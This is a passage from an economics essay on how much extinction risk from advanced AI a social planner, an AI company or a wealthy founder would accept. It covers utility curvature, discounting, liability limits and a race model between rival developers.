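The company in the earlier illustration accepts odds of catastrophe 43 times as high as the planner does. If the planner's cutoff is a 4.9% probability of catastrophe, as in Jones's model, the company's cutoff is 69%. The 69% depends as much on the assumed shares of the gains and losses as on Jones's model.

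The models also treat the risk as fixed, but safety research might reduce it. Jones notes in the paper's conclusion that it may be best to delay using the AI until the risk stops falling. If waiting is possible, a risk below the cutoff is not a sufficient reason to go ahead. A 2025 paper by Jones examines how much to spend on reducing the risk.

If γ is 2 and an AI offering 10% growth carries a 4% extinction risk, using the AI is better than never using it, because the risk is below the 4.9% cutoff. In an illustrative calculation with the second model's numbers, waiting five years, with 2% growth in the meantime, is better still if it reduces the risk to about 3.4% or less. At γ = 2, the missed growth lowers welfare so little that a cut in the risk of less than one percentage point makes up for it.

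Houlden's answer is less clear for a shorter delay in the first model. A six-month pause lowers the annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on γ and the discount rate, the pause raises welfare by up to 3.27% or lowers it by around 0.4%. Houlden later found an error in a companion calculation of the best length of pause, and the corrected code shows that pausing is worthwhile in additional cases.

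How much a delay improves safety depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes this uncertainty central to its model of an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger systems and research on safety. In the model, some of the danger builds up each month a system is in use, and the rest comes from each step to a more powerful system. Slowing down adds months of the first kind of danger and does not reduce the second, unless the laboratory uses the time to learn how to make its systems safer.

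In Gan's numerical scenario, developing the most powerful system at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The laboratory can instead wait while its computing power grows, then follow the same path using a smaller share of it. If it puts everything it can spare into safety research, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures depend on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on a particular assumption about how productive safety research is.

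Gan reports the risk and the cost to customers separately and does not work out whether an 8% risk is acceptable. If losing control were as bad as extinction, a planner with γ = 2 would reject that risk, since they would accept at most 7.1% even for infinite wealth. If the AI also halved the death rate, the planner's limit would be well above 8%.

### Whether γ means anything for a gamble this large

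All the cutoffs in the second model depend on γ, and the evidence on its value comes from ordinary saving and investment. Elminejad and colleagues found averages from 1 to 7, depending on the context. In illustrative calculations for an AI that brings 10% growth and no medical benefit, the cutoff is about 36% at γ = 1, 10% at γ = 1.5 and 0.3% at γ = 7. Measured in odds, the highest cutoff is about 190 times the lowest. Two planners who disagree about γ can therefore be several times further apart than the company in the illustration and the planner, who differ by a factor of 43.

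Growiec and Prettner, who use the same kind of utility function, call its application to existential risk "an uncharted territory". They doubt that a person's willingness to shift consumption between years is a guide to what risks humanity should take. Even a single person's utility curve is uncertain, because data on what people pay for safety determine it only near present incomes. Two curves can fit the data equally well even if utility has a ceiling in only one of them.

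Asking the question without γ removes part of this difficulty. To set a cutoff, the planner needs to know how much better a year of life could become. The best possible year is a third better than a year today if γ is 1.5, one-sixth better if γ is 2, and one-twelfth better if γ is 3. Someone who thinks that great wealth would make life twice as good should reject all three values, whatever the studies of investors find. They would accept a risk of up to 50% to get there at once, if life would otherwise stay as it is. How much better life could become is still a guess, but people can debate it by asking what the money would buy.

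Jones also used the model in reverse, judging a value of γ by the risk it implied. He would never take the one-in-three chance that resulted from γ = 1 (log utility), which convinced him that he was "not log utility at all". This is a reasonable way to find out which assumptions one is willing to accept. But if a reader picks γ = 2 or 3 because the result at γ = 1 seems reckless, the low cutoffs that follow aren't independent evidence that large risks are unacceptable, because the reader chose γ on the basis of that judgement.

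A reader who refuses a one-in-three risk for more consumption may also want to refuse a one-in-four risk for a doubled lifespan, but raising γ won't justify that refusal. When AI halves the death rate, the cutoff is 26.5% at γ = 3 and about 25% at γ = 7, and it never falls below 25%, however high γ goes. The reader would have to change another assumption, such as that AI would double lifespans or that nothing else would.

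Another candidate is how the model treats extinction. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is 10% either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could justify lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner give one reason for the difference, which is that the population can recover if some people survive to have children, but not after extinction.

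## Whose lives count and how the future is weighed

The planner in Jones's second model counts people not yet born, discounts the future at about 2% a year, and regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Another planner could reject any of these choices while agreeing with Jones about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Depending on these choices, the social cutoff can be below 1% or above 90%.

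### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk would be worth taking if only the interests of people alive today mattered. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the AI kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

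(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would still be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In an illustrative calculation, discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to 44%, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The limit also depends on how long a person expects to live. Someone who expects to live 10 more years would accept a risk of 76%, and someone who expects 60 more years would accept 34%. Bostrom likewise concludes, in general terms, that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

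The planner can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year and the planner doesn't discount, the planner does best to launch immediately if the starting risk is 5%, wait eight months if it is 20%, and wait nine years if it is 50%. In the last two cases, the planner launches once the risk has fallen to about 19%. Below that level, the deaths from other causes during another year of waiting would outweigh the gain in safety.

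The model exaggerates those deaths because it gives everyone the same 2.5% risk of dying each year, instead of one that rises with age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. In an illustrative calculation with that death rate, the planner waits until the risk from AI falls to about 6%. From a starting risk of 20%, this takes 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less if the calculation includes the ageing of people now alive. The 97% limit doesn't depend on the assumption of a constant risk of dying, but the case for short delays does. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the real system.

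Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that living people don't care only about their own well-being, and that many of them want humanity to have a future. Bostrom considers concern for relatives, but only living ones, and argues that it roughly cancels out because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. Concern for unborn descendants doesn't cancel, because nobody who will be born in 2200 can die while we wait.

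Haggstrom also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom doesn't discuss. No cutoff resolves this objection, because a gamble can raise average life expectancy even if most people would refuse it. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, but Haggstrom fears that policymakers will take the analysis literally.

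### Giving weight to people not yet born

Even slight concern for future people changes Bostrom's answer. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity would last another million years at its present size with or without AI. The future then holds a million years of life for every person now alive. A planner who values a year of a future person's life at 1% of a year of a living person's life adds 10,000 years to both sides of the comparison:

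(1 − x) × (1,400 + 10,000) > 40 + 10,000

The limit falls from 97% to 12%. If the planner values future and present years equally, it falls to 0.14%.

The limit rises again if AI would make humanity's future longer. If war or engineered diseases would otherwise end humanity after 100,000 years on average, and AI would extend that to a million, a planner who counts everyone equally would accept a risk of up to 90%. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could also increase these other dangers, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

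A larger population has a similar effect. In Jones's first model, where the planner chooses how many years to run the AI, Houlden shows that population growth offsets extinction risk one for one. If running the AI made the population grow by 0.6% a year, a planner who counts the extra people in full would treat a 1% annual risk of extinction as if it were 0.4%. If the population grew by 1% or more, it would always be worth running the AI for another year.

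Houlden mentions a well-known difficulty with this way of counting. A planner who maximises expected total welfare will accept a 50–50 gamble between extinction and slightly more than doubling welfare every time someone offers it. After ten such gambles, humanity's chance of survival is below 1 in 1,000. Readers who find this absurd have a reason to doubt the high cutoffs that come from adding people, whatever they think of AI.

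### How strongly to discount

Jones tests what happens when the planner gives the future more weight. In the second model, the effective discount rate, which also includes the death rate, falls from 2% to 0.55%. If the AI halves the death rate, the effective discount rate falls from 1.5% to 0.05%. The table gives the cutoffs before and after the change for an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite.

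| γ | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% → 91.0% | 95.1% → 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% → 3.1% | 30.4% → 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% → 0.9% | 26.9% → 91.0% |

When the death rate doesn't change, a planner who cares more about the future takes less risk, because infinite wealth mainly benefits the generations who live before ordinary growth has brought people close to the utility ceiling. At γ = 2, ordinary growth leaves half of the one-seventh gap for AI to close if the discount rate is 2%, but only 22% of it if the rate is 0.55%, which lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective rate does.

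The same planner takes far more risk when AI halves the death rate, because the discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. A benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 1 divided by the discount rate, so its value rises from 182 to 2,000. Lower mortality alone therefore makes the future 11 times as valuable, and the planner will accept a 10-in-11 chance of losing it. In the baseline, the same cut in mortality lowers the rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future only a third more valuable.

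Most of that elevenfold gain comes from extra people. The population grows half a percentage point faster forever, so after 1,000 years it is about 150 times as large as it would have been. Jones also gives an example without this compounding growth, in which the same number of people are born each year, AI doubles their lifespan, and the planner doesn't discount the future. Welfare then doubles, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%.

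Like the baseline cutoff, the 91% figure falls sharply if ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in 20 years anyway. In an illustrative calculation at γ = 2, it drops to about 10%, because a 20-year head start makes the population only about 10% larger permanently.

A single discount rate also combines how much people discount their own old age with how much society should discount later generations. Houlden sets out a version of Jones's model with a separate rate for each. In an illustrative calculation that leaves out income gains, doubling lifespans justifies an extinction risk of about 25% if people discount their own futures at 1% and the number of births stays constant. This result holds however little society discounts later generations, because extinction and longer lives affect every generation in the same proportion.

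Caring more about the future can also be a reason to wait. In Houlden's model, the planner can pause for any length of time while the AI's annual extinction risk falls by 10% or 20% a year. The best pause is 5 years in one case, which cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which cuts it to 0.27%. In many other cases, the best choice in the original results was not to pause, but with the corrected code of August 2025, pausing is better in some of them.

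### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Growiec and Prettner calculate several limits, including the 0.28% one, for an AI that takes over the economy's main decisions. Their central case assumes γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate, and growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. In that case, the planner's limits depend on how the AI might cause extinction.

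| Danger | When the planner accepts the AI |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a later date | Only if it is at least 196 years away |
| Extinction at the moment of takeover | Only if the probability is below 0.28% |
| A 0.003% risk at takeover, then possible extinction after 50 years because nobody can correct the AI's goals | Only if the probability that its goals are uncorrectable is below 1.2% |
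| An annual risk that keeps rising as people get richer | Never |
| An annual risk that rises towards a maximum | Only if the maximum is below about 0.009% |

The 196 years and the 0.28% express the same trade-off. At a 3% discount rate, a loss 196 years away counts 0.28% as much as the same loss today. If the takeover happened now, certain extinction in 2222 would be as bad as a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would require 613 years at a 1% discount rate and 3,567 years at 0.2%.

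Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures support this at γ = 1, where cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. At γ = 1.5, however, the same cut lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%. The results differ because utility has no ceiling at γ = 1, so the benefit of fast growth keeps increasing for as long as that growth lasts, and a patient planner gives the later gains more weight. At γ = 1.5 utility has a ceiling, and slow growth eventually gets most of the way to it, so a patient planner has less reason to risk extinction for faster growth.

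Two assumptions explain nearly all of the difference between 0.28% and Jones's 25–30%. First, Growiec and Prettner's utility function puts a very high value on life. Using Jones's value instead would raise the limit to about 16%. Second, they leave out gains in life expectancy. In an illustrative calculation, halving a 1% death rate and changing nothing else raises the limit to about 17%. Making both changes raises it to about 30%, close to Jones's 29% at γ = 2.

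Growiec and Prettner briefly discuss longer lives, but they treat them as equivalent to a lower risk of extinction from causes other than AI, a risk they consider tiny compared with that from AI. In Jones's model, the benefit comes from lowering people's ordinary risk of dying, which is about 1% a year. That is thousands of times the natural risk of extinction, since Growiec and Prettner think natural causes would take at least a few hundred thousand years to end humanity.

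Their other main result is how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger. They calculate it only for γ = 1, because they find that at higher values the planner would give up almost everything or not build the AI at all. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because with the economy growing at 30% a year, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years.

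The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid even a 1% risk of extinction at takeover and a further 1% risk 50 years later. Growiec and Prettner link this case to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. The 10% figure assumes that an AI takeover is certain, but their breakdown of LeCun's estimate gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance. In an illustrative calculation with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner who had to pay before knowing whether a takeover would happen would give up about 0.14% of consumption a year.

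### Whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths

A planner who would rather accept the certain death of one person in ten than a 10% chance that everyone dies is averse to catastrophe itself. Jones's planner does not have this aversion.

Besides the chance that survivors can rebuild the population, Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for this preference: natural selection should have made us more averse to risks that everyone shares than to equal risks that each person faces separately. However, a shared risk can seem fairer because nobody lives at the expense of an unlucky few. A planner who already includes unborn generations in the loss from extinction shouldn't add a further penalty for their absence, because that would count the same loss twice.

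If a planner considers extinction twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the highest acceptable odds of extinction fall by half. At γ = 2 with 10% growth, the highest acceptable probability falls from 4.9% to about 2.5%, or from 29% to about 17% if AI also halves the death rate. If extinction is ten times as bad, these limits are about 0.5% and 4%. These are illustrative calculations. Unlike a higher γ, aversion to catastrophe can therefore justify rejecting a doubled lifespan that comes with a one-in-four risk of extinction.

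Evidence about how much worse extinction is than separate deaths would be hard to find, because smoke detectors and car safety options protect people only from the latter. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a higher discount rate can stand in for extra aversion to extinction. This doesn't work for an immediate risk. Raising the rate from 3% to 5% leaves their central limit at 0.28%, whereas a planner who thought extinction twice as bad would halve the limit.

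### What each choice does to the wedge

The company in the earlier illustration stood to gain $750 billion or lose $1.75 trillion, and would accept a risk of up to 30%. Its payoff doesn't depend on whose lives a planner counts, so that choice changes the wedge only by moving the social cutoff. The table compares the highest risk the company would accept with the highest that several planners would accept. The comparison is only illustrative, because a company selling much longer lives might expect larger profits and accept more than 30%.

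| The planner's choices | Social cutoff | Company's odds compared with the planner's |
|---|---|---|
| Living people only, no discounting | 97% | 1/80 |
| Jones's model with less discounting, death rate halved, γ = 2 | 91% | 1/24 |
| Living people only, 3% discounting | 44% | 1/2 |
| Jones's baseline, death rate halved, γ = 2 | 29% | about equal |
| The same, with extinction twice as bad | 17% | 2 times |
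| Living people, plus future people at 1% weight | 12% | 3 times |
| Jones's model with less discounting, death rate unchanged, γ = 2 | 3% | 13 times |
| Growiec and Prettner's central case | 0.28% | 150 times |
| Living and future people equally, no discounting | 0.14% | 300 times |

A planner who counts only living people may consider the company too cautious. Such a planner can also agree closely with the company's founders if the founders think about their own lives. Like everyone else, they would be killed by extinction and saved by a cure for ageing. Measured in years of life, a founder's share of the gains is about the same as their share of the losses, so a/b is close to 1. Profit and fame can still make the founder more willing to take risks.

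If society is averse to extinction as such and the developer isn't, the gap between the risk the developer takes and the socially optimal risk widens. Growiec and Prettner think the few political leaders and chief executives likely to make the decision have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. They infer this from these people's public appearances and careers, which is weak evidence.

Future people gain from a successful launch as well as lose from a failed one, so counting them widens the gap between private and socially optimal risk-taking only if they have more to lose than to gain. They usually do, because someone born in 2200 would lose everything in an extinction but would enjoy most of the benefits of growth and medicine even if the company waited for a safer system. The exception is a benefit they would otherwise never receive, such as protection from a war or plague that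 would have ended humanity before they were born. If only AI could provide that protection, a planner who cared about future people might accept more risk than the company would.

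## What a developer stands to lose

In a catastrophe, a company can lose no more than it is worth, but a person can also lose their life. In Jones's analysis, the value of that life depends heavily on how rich the person is.

### A company that can lose only its own value

Suppose that a company is worth V today, that a successful release would multiply its value by k, and that a catastrophe would leave it worthless. Shareholders have limited liability, so they don't have to pay the company's debts out of their own pockets. If they care only about the average value of their shares, they gain from the release when

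(1 − p) × kV ≥ V

The private cutoff is therefore 1 − 1/k. If success would multiply the company's value by ten, the owners gain from releasing at any risk below 90%. At a risk of 80%, they have a one-in-five chance of owning ten times as much, which on average is worth twice what they have now. If success would only double the company's value, their cutoff is 50%. The $1.75 trillion company in the earlier illustration stood to gain $750 billion, so k is about 1.43 and the cutoff is again 30%.

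The formula assumes that the company keeps its value if it holds the system back. But investors who are counting on a release may sell their shares if it doesn't happen, lowering the company's value. If holding back would halve the value of the $1.75 trillion company, its cutoff would rise from 30% to 65%, because the owners would have less to lose.

### The judgment-proof problem

Even without limited liability, nobody can pay more than they own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how this affects people and firms that might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way.

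Suppose that spending x on care leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral firm that must pay for every accident it causes, but whose assets A are smaller than H, minimises x + p(x) × A instead. It therefore ignores any harm beyond A when choosing its level of care.

Suppose a $50 million safety system cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The system prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A firm with $1 billion in assets would save only $10 million on average, so it would not buy the system. Only a firm with at least $5 billion in assets would buy it.

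A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause may also take up an activity it should avoid. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility compares the plant's benefit with its spending on safety plus the expected loss of its own assets, x + p(x) × A, when it should compare the benefit with that spending plus the full expected harm, x + p(x) × H. An AI company could make both mistakes by releasing a system it should have held back and spending too little on making it safe.

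The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less than proper care. In the illustration, a firm that buys the safety system would escape liability, so $2.5 billion in assets would be enough to make the purchase worthwhile. But a negligence rule does not stop firms from taking up too many risky activities, because a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

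For the catastrophe that kills 340 million people, a precaution that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to society. It is worth $17.5 billion to the owners of the $1.75 trillion company, who would reject it if it cost more. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages, but the owners would lose the company and have no use for their other investments.

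Whether an AI company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. A company worth $1.75 trillion might be able to pay for the hurricane, but it could pay for at most 11% of the pandemic.

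*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. It concludes that the largest technology companies could pay it, but many AI start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, and its value has since grown almost thirtyfold. But a company's valuation is the value of its shares, not cash it can spend, and a company that had just caused a disaster would have to raise the money from worried investors.

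Trout also criticises the standard judgment-proof model for counting only a firm's current financial assets. The model leaves out future profits, the privileges a firm might lose in bankruptcy, and everything its leaders value apart from money. Using the firm's market value instead would include expected future profits, because investors pay for them, but it would still leave out what the leaders want and the fact that they could die.

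### A person who would die too

The size of the population doesn't affect the planner's choice in Jones's first model, because everyone gets the same growth and faces the same chance of death. A selfish person with average consumption and an average share of the gains would therefore make the same choice as the planner.

This person ignores the deaths of eight billion other people, but also ignores their gains. The person's shares of the benefit and the loss are both one in eight billion, so a/b is 1.

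Selfishness can justify a good deal of caution. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models a selfish decision-maker who values the rest of their life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average US consumption. They would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. A developer who valued their own life this way would want a large reward before accepting even a 1% risk of death.

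The selfish person's choice matches the planner's only if that person's decision determines the risk. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, for example, each investor ignores their small effect on a shared risk and so may invest too much. But in an example with two industries, investors build too little AI capacity in one of them, because extra capacity there would reduce the total AI effort diverted from useful work.

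The match also requires that the catastrophe comes soon. AI Impacts points out that in many scenarios it would come decades after the decisions that caused it, so a developer could enjoy the benefits first. Suppose a person has 40 years left, doesn't discount the future, and has a γ of 2. They would accept a 7.7% risk of immediate death to double their consumption. If the catastrophe were delayed by 20 years, they would accept a 15% risk, and with a 30-year delay, 31%. A planner who also counts later generations has much less reason to accept more risk because of a delay, since those generations lose everything in either case.

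### Unequal gains, preferences and beliefs

A developer who would die in an immediate catastrophe can still have a higher limit than the planner if they receive more than an average share of the gains. The effect of these extra gains depends on γ. The table gives illustrative cutoffs for a developer who starts with average consumption, would die in a catastrophe, and would otherwise live as they do now. The cutoffs are based on everyone else's consumption doubling if the release succeeds.

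| Developer's consumption after success | Cutoff at γ = 1 | Cutoff at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's, like everyone else's | 10% | 7.7% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |

At γ = 2, this developer would not accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for any amount of money, which in odds is only twice the planner's limit. At γ = 1, a thousandfold gain raises the acceptable odds tenfold. For the same gain, a company that treats the catastrophe as a bankruptcy would accept up to a 99.9% chance of catastrophe.

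Concentrated gains can also lower the limit that the public would choose. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote to Chen's specification, models a breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the ordinary household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. The household would refuse such a breakthrough even with no risk of extinction, while the owners of private AI shares would gain.

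A developer who is less risk-averse than the planner also accepts more risk. In Jones's second model, a developer with γ close to 1 would accept a risk of up to 35%, while a planner with γ = 2 would accept only up to 4.9%. Nobody has measured γ for the people who run AI companies, so lower risk aversion is only a possible cause of excessive risk-taking.

A developer who underestimates the odds of catastrophe by a factor of ten would accept true odds up to ten times higher than they intend. If they mean to release only when the probability of catastrophe is at most 4.9%, they would release at a true probability of up to 34%.

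In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer's private choice with both an externality and differing beliefs. The developer doesn't fully count the harm to other people and is at least as optimistic as the rest of society about how large that harm will be. Guerreiro and his coauthors assume this optimism because of concerns that developers underestimate such harm. They also assume that the difference in initial beliefs is permanent, so the developer doesn't become more worried on learning that the public is more worried.

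### Why wealth should make a founder more cautious

The founder of a successful AI company consumes far more than the average person, and in Jones's analysis this makes them less willing to gamble. A rich person has a better life to lose and, if γ is above 1, gains less utility from an extra 10% of consumption. The value of a year of life, v(c), is 6 for an average American. For someone who consumes 100 times as much, it is about 11 at γ = 1 and 699 at γ = 2.

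The highest annual risk a person would tolerate for 10% growth is 10% divided by v(c). The table gives illustrative results at different levels of consumption.

| Consumption compared with the US average | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Average | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 times | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.015% |
| 100 times | 0.9% | 0.014% | 0.00015% |

At Jones's figure of $40,000 for average annual consumption, the founder in the last row spends $4 million a year. If AI carried a 1% annual risk of extinction and γ = 1, an average person would want to run it for 40 years, but the founder would not want to switch it on. At γ = 2, the founder would tolerate as much risk as an average person only if the founder's consumption grew more than 100 times as fast as everyone else's.

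Jones concludes that poor people, in the poorest countries and in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. A rich founder who acted only in their own interest might therefore hold back a system that many poorer people would want.

Jones's formula for the value of life becomes unreliable at very low and very high levels of consumption. At γ = 2, it implies that anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the US average, would be better off dead. It also implies that the founder who consumes $4 million a year would pay about $110 million, or 28 years of consumption, to avoid a 0.1% risk of death. At γ = 1, the founder would pay about $1.7 million, or five months of consumption, which is easier to believe. The calculations support the view that wealth makes people more careful with their lives, but the 0.014% figure is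 probably far too low for a real founder.

Founders may want things other than consumption. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to pay for an accident. If Trout is right, the prospect of financial losses has little influence on what they do. But this is an intuition about two people, who might also act this way because they think an accident is very unlikely.

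A wealthy developer may still take large risks for power, fame or a sense of mission, because γ limits only the value of consumption. At γ = 2, the founder who spends $4 million a year has a utility of 6.99 out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-time risk of only 0.14%. If being the person who built the technology added 1 to the founder's utility, about a seventh of the value of their life, they would accept a risk of about 13%, and if success made their life twice as good, they would accept 50%.

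A mission can also make a founder more cautious. If the founder who gains 1 from success also counts the end of humanity as a loss equal to their own death, their total loss doubles and the cutoff falls from 13% to about 7%.

### How the wedge varies with γ

The gap between the risk a developer accepts and the socially optimal risk depends on whether the developer behaves like a company or like a person. The next table uses Jones's second model, with 10% growth and no medical benefits. The company, taken from the earlier illustration, accepts odds 43 times the planner's. The person is a founder who consumes 100 times the average. The last two columns are illustrative calculations.

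| γ | Planner, or an average person who would die too | Rich founder who wants only consumption | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 24% | 96% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.05% | 69% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.0002% | 45% |

In every row, the company accepts much more risk than the planner, and the founder accepts less. A founder who controls a company could therefore want it to take far less risk than would maximise its share price, unless they also want power, fame or the success of a mission.

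The figures for the company assume that it receives 2.2% of society's gains whatever the value of γ. When γ is higher, extra consumption adds less to welfare, so the total gain and the company's share of it are worth less in today's dollars. A 96% risk is justified only if success would multiply the company's value by 24, to $42 trillion. For the 69% and 45% cutoffs, the company's value after success would be $5.6 trillion and $3.2 trillion.

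But a company's profits could be enormous even if the extra consumption did little for people's welfare. If success multiplied the company's value by ten at every γ, its cutoff would be 90% in all three rows. The odds at that cutoff would be about 17 times the planner's at γ = 1.01, 175 times at γ = 2 and 465 times at γ = 3, an increase that a fixed factor of 43 does not capture.

The factor of 43 also covers only the deaths of 340 million Americans, while Jones's cutoffs are for human extinction. Valuing all eight billion lives at $10 million each would raise the factor to about 1,000 and put the company's cutoff at 95% or more in every row. The company would then also collect 2.2% of the whole world's gains, a share worth nearly $1,000 trillion at γ = 1.01.

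The calculation's least realistic assumption is that the owners would survive. Suppose a shareholder has $10,000 in a company whose value would rise tenfold if the release went well, and values their own life at $10 million. If they expect no other benefit from the release, they stand to gain $90,000 or lose about $10 million, so they should want the company to accept a risk of at most about 0.9%. Someone with $1 million in the company would accept about 45%, if they valued every dollar equally. The 90% cutoff for the same company applies only if its managers maximise the share price and give no weight to shareholders' lives.

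## Why a shared catastrophe may not deter rivals

A developer who would die in a catastrophe has a strong reason to hold back a dangerous system. That reason disappears if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system. The developer then faces the same chance of death either way, and holding back only gives the rival the prize.

David Tan, a finance researcher, models this problem in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026). In his model, a firm with no rival to fear will accept up to about twice the odds of catastrophe that a social planner would, and a firm that fears a rival will accept much higher odds still.

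### How the loss cancels

Two rivals are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work a person can. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra also fits two companies. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each rival D. Their expected payoffs are

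leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose that I is 1, D is 100, the chance of safety is 90%, and the follower gets nothing. A deployment by either rival then gives both an expected loss of 10 from catastrophe. If the prize is worth 5, the leader's expected payoff is 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and the follower's is −10. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which would leave each at zero. But a firm that expects its rival to deploy does better by deploying first.

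Tan finds the prize at which leading becomes better than following by setting the two payoffs equal. The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears on both sides and cancels. This leaves (1 − 2S)πV = I, so the required prize does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

The prize grows as the technology improves, and each firm has to decide when to deploy. Suppose a firm expects its rival to deploy once the prize reaches 12.2. The firm would do better to deploy at 12, because it then loses 0.2 on average, compared with 10 if the rival deploys first. The rival can work this out and deploy at 11.8. By the same reasoning, the firms keep choosing earlier dates until leading is no better than following, which in this example happens when the prize is worth only 1.1.

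### Three thresholds for the prize

Tan compares this preemption threshold, at which a firm deploys to avoid being second, with two others. At the survival threshold, deploying is worthwhile even after the firm counts its own expected loss from a catastrophe. At the planner's threshold, deploying is worthwhile after the planner counts both rivals' losses.

| Threshold | Formula | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
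|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I / [(1 − 2S)π] | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Survival | [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π] | 12.2 | 112.2 |
| Planner's | [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π | 23.3 | 223.3 |

When the prize is worth between 1.1 and 12.2, a firm deploys out of fear of its rival, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the range because it raises the prize needed to justify the risk but doesn't change the prize at which firms start to deploy.

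The paper contains a sign error here. It measures the range as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold and reports that this difference rises with D, but it falls. The correct width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, which grows by (1 − π)/[(1 − S)π] for each extra unit of D, or 0.11 in the example. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates the model and gives the condition for the range to exist as D > IS/[(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. Any shared loss is enough if the follower gets nothing, but D must exceed 5 if the follower gets a quarter of the prize.

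In an illustrative calculation with the same numbers and a prize of 5, the planner would deploy at a risk of up to 2%, and a firm with no rival at up to 3.8%. A firm that is sure its rival will deploy would accept up to 80%, because a 20% chance of winning 5 covers the cost of 1. If D were 1,000, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2% for the planner and 0.4% for the firm with no rival, but stay at 80% for the firm with a rival.

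Tan's planner counts only the two rivals. If they are governments that speak for their populations, this leaves out the rest of the world. If they are companies, it leaves out nearly everyone, including most of the people who would gain from a safe system.

### Liability and a shared prize

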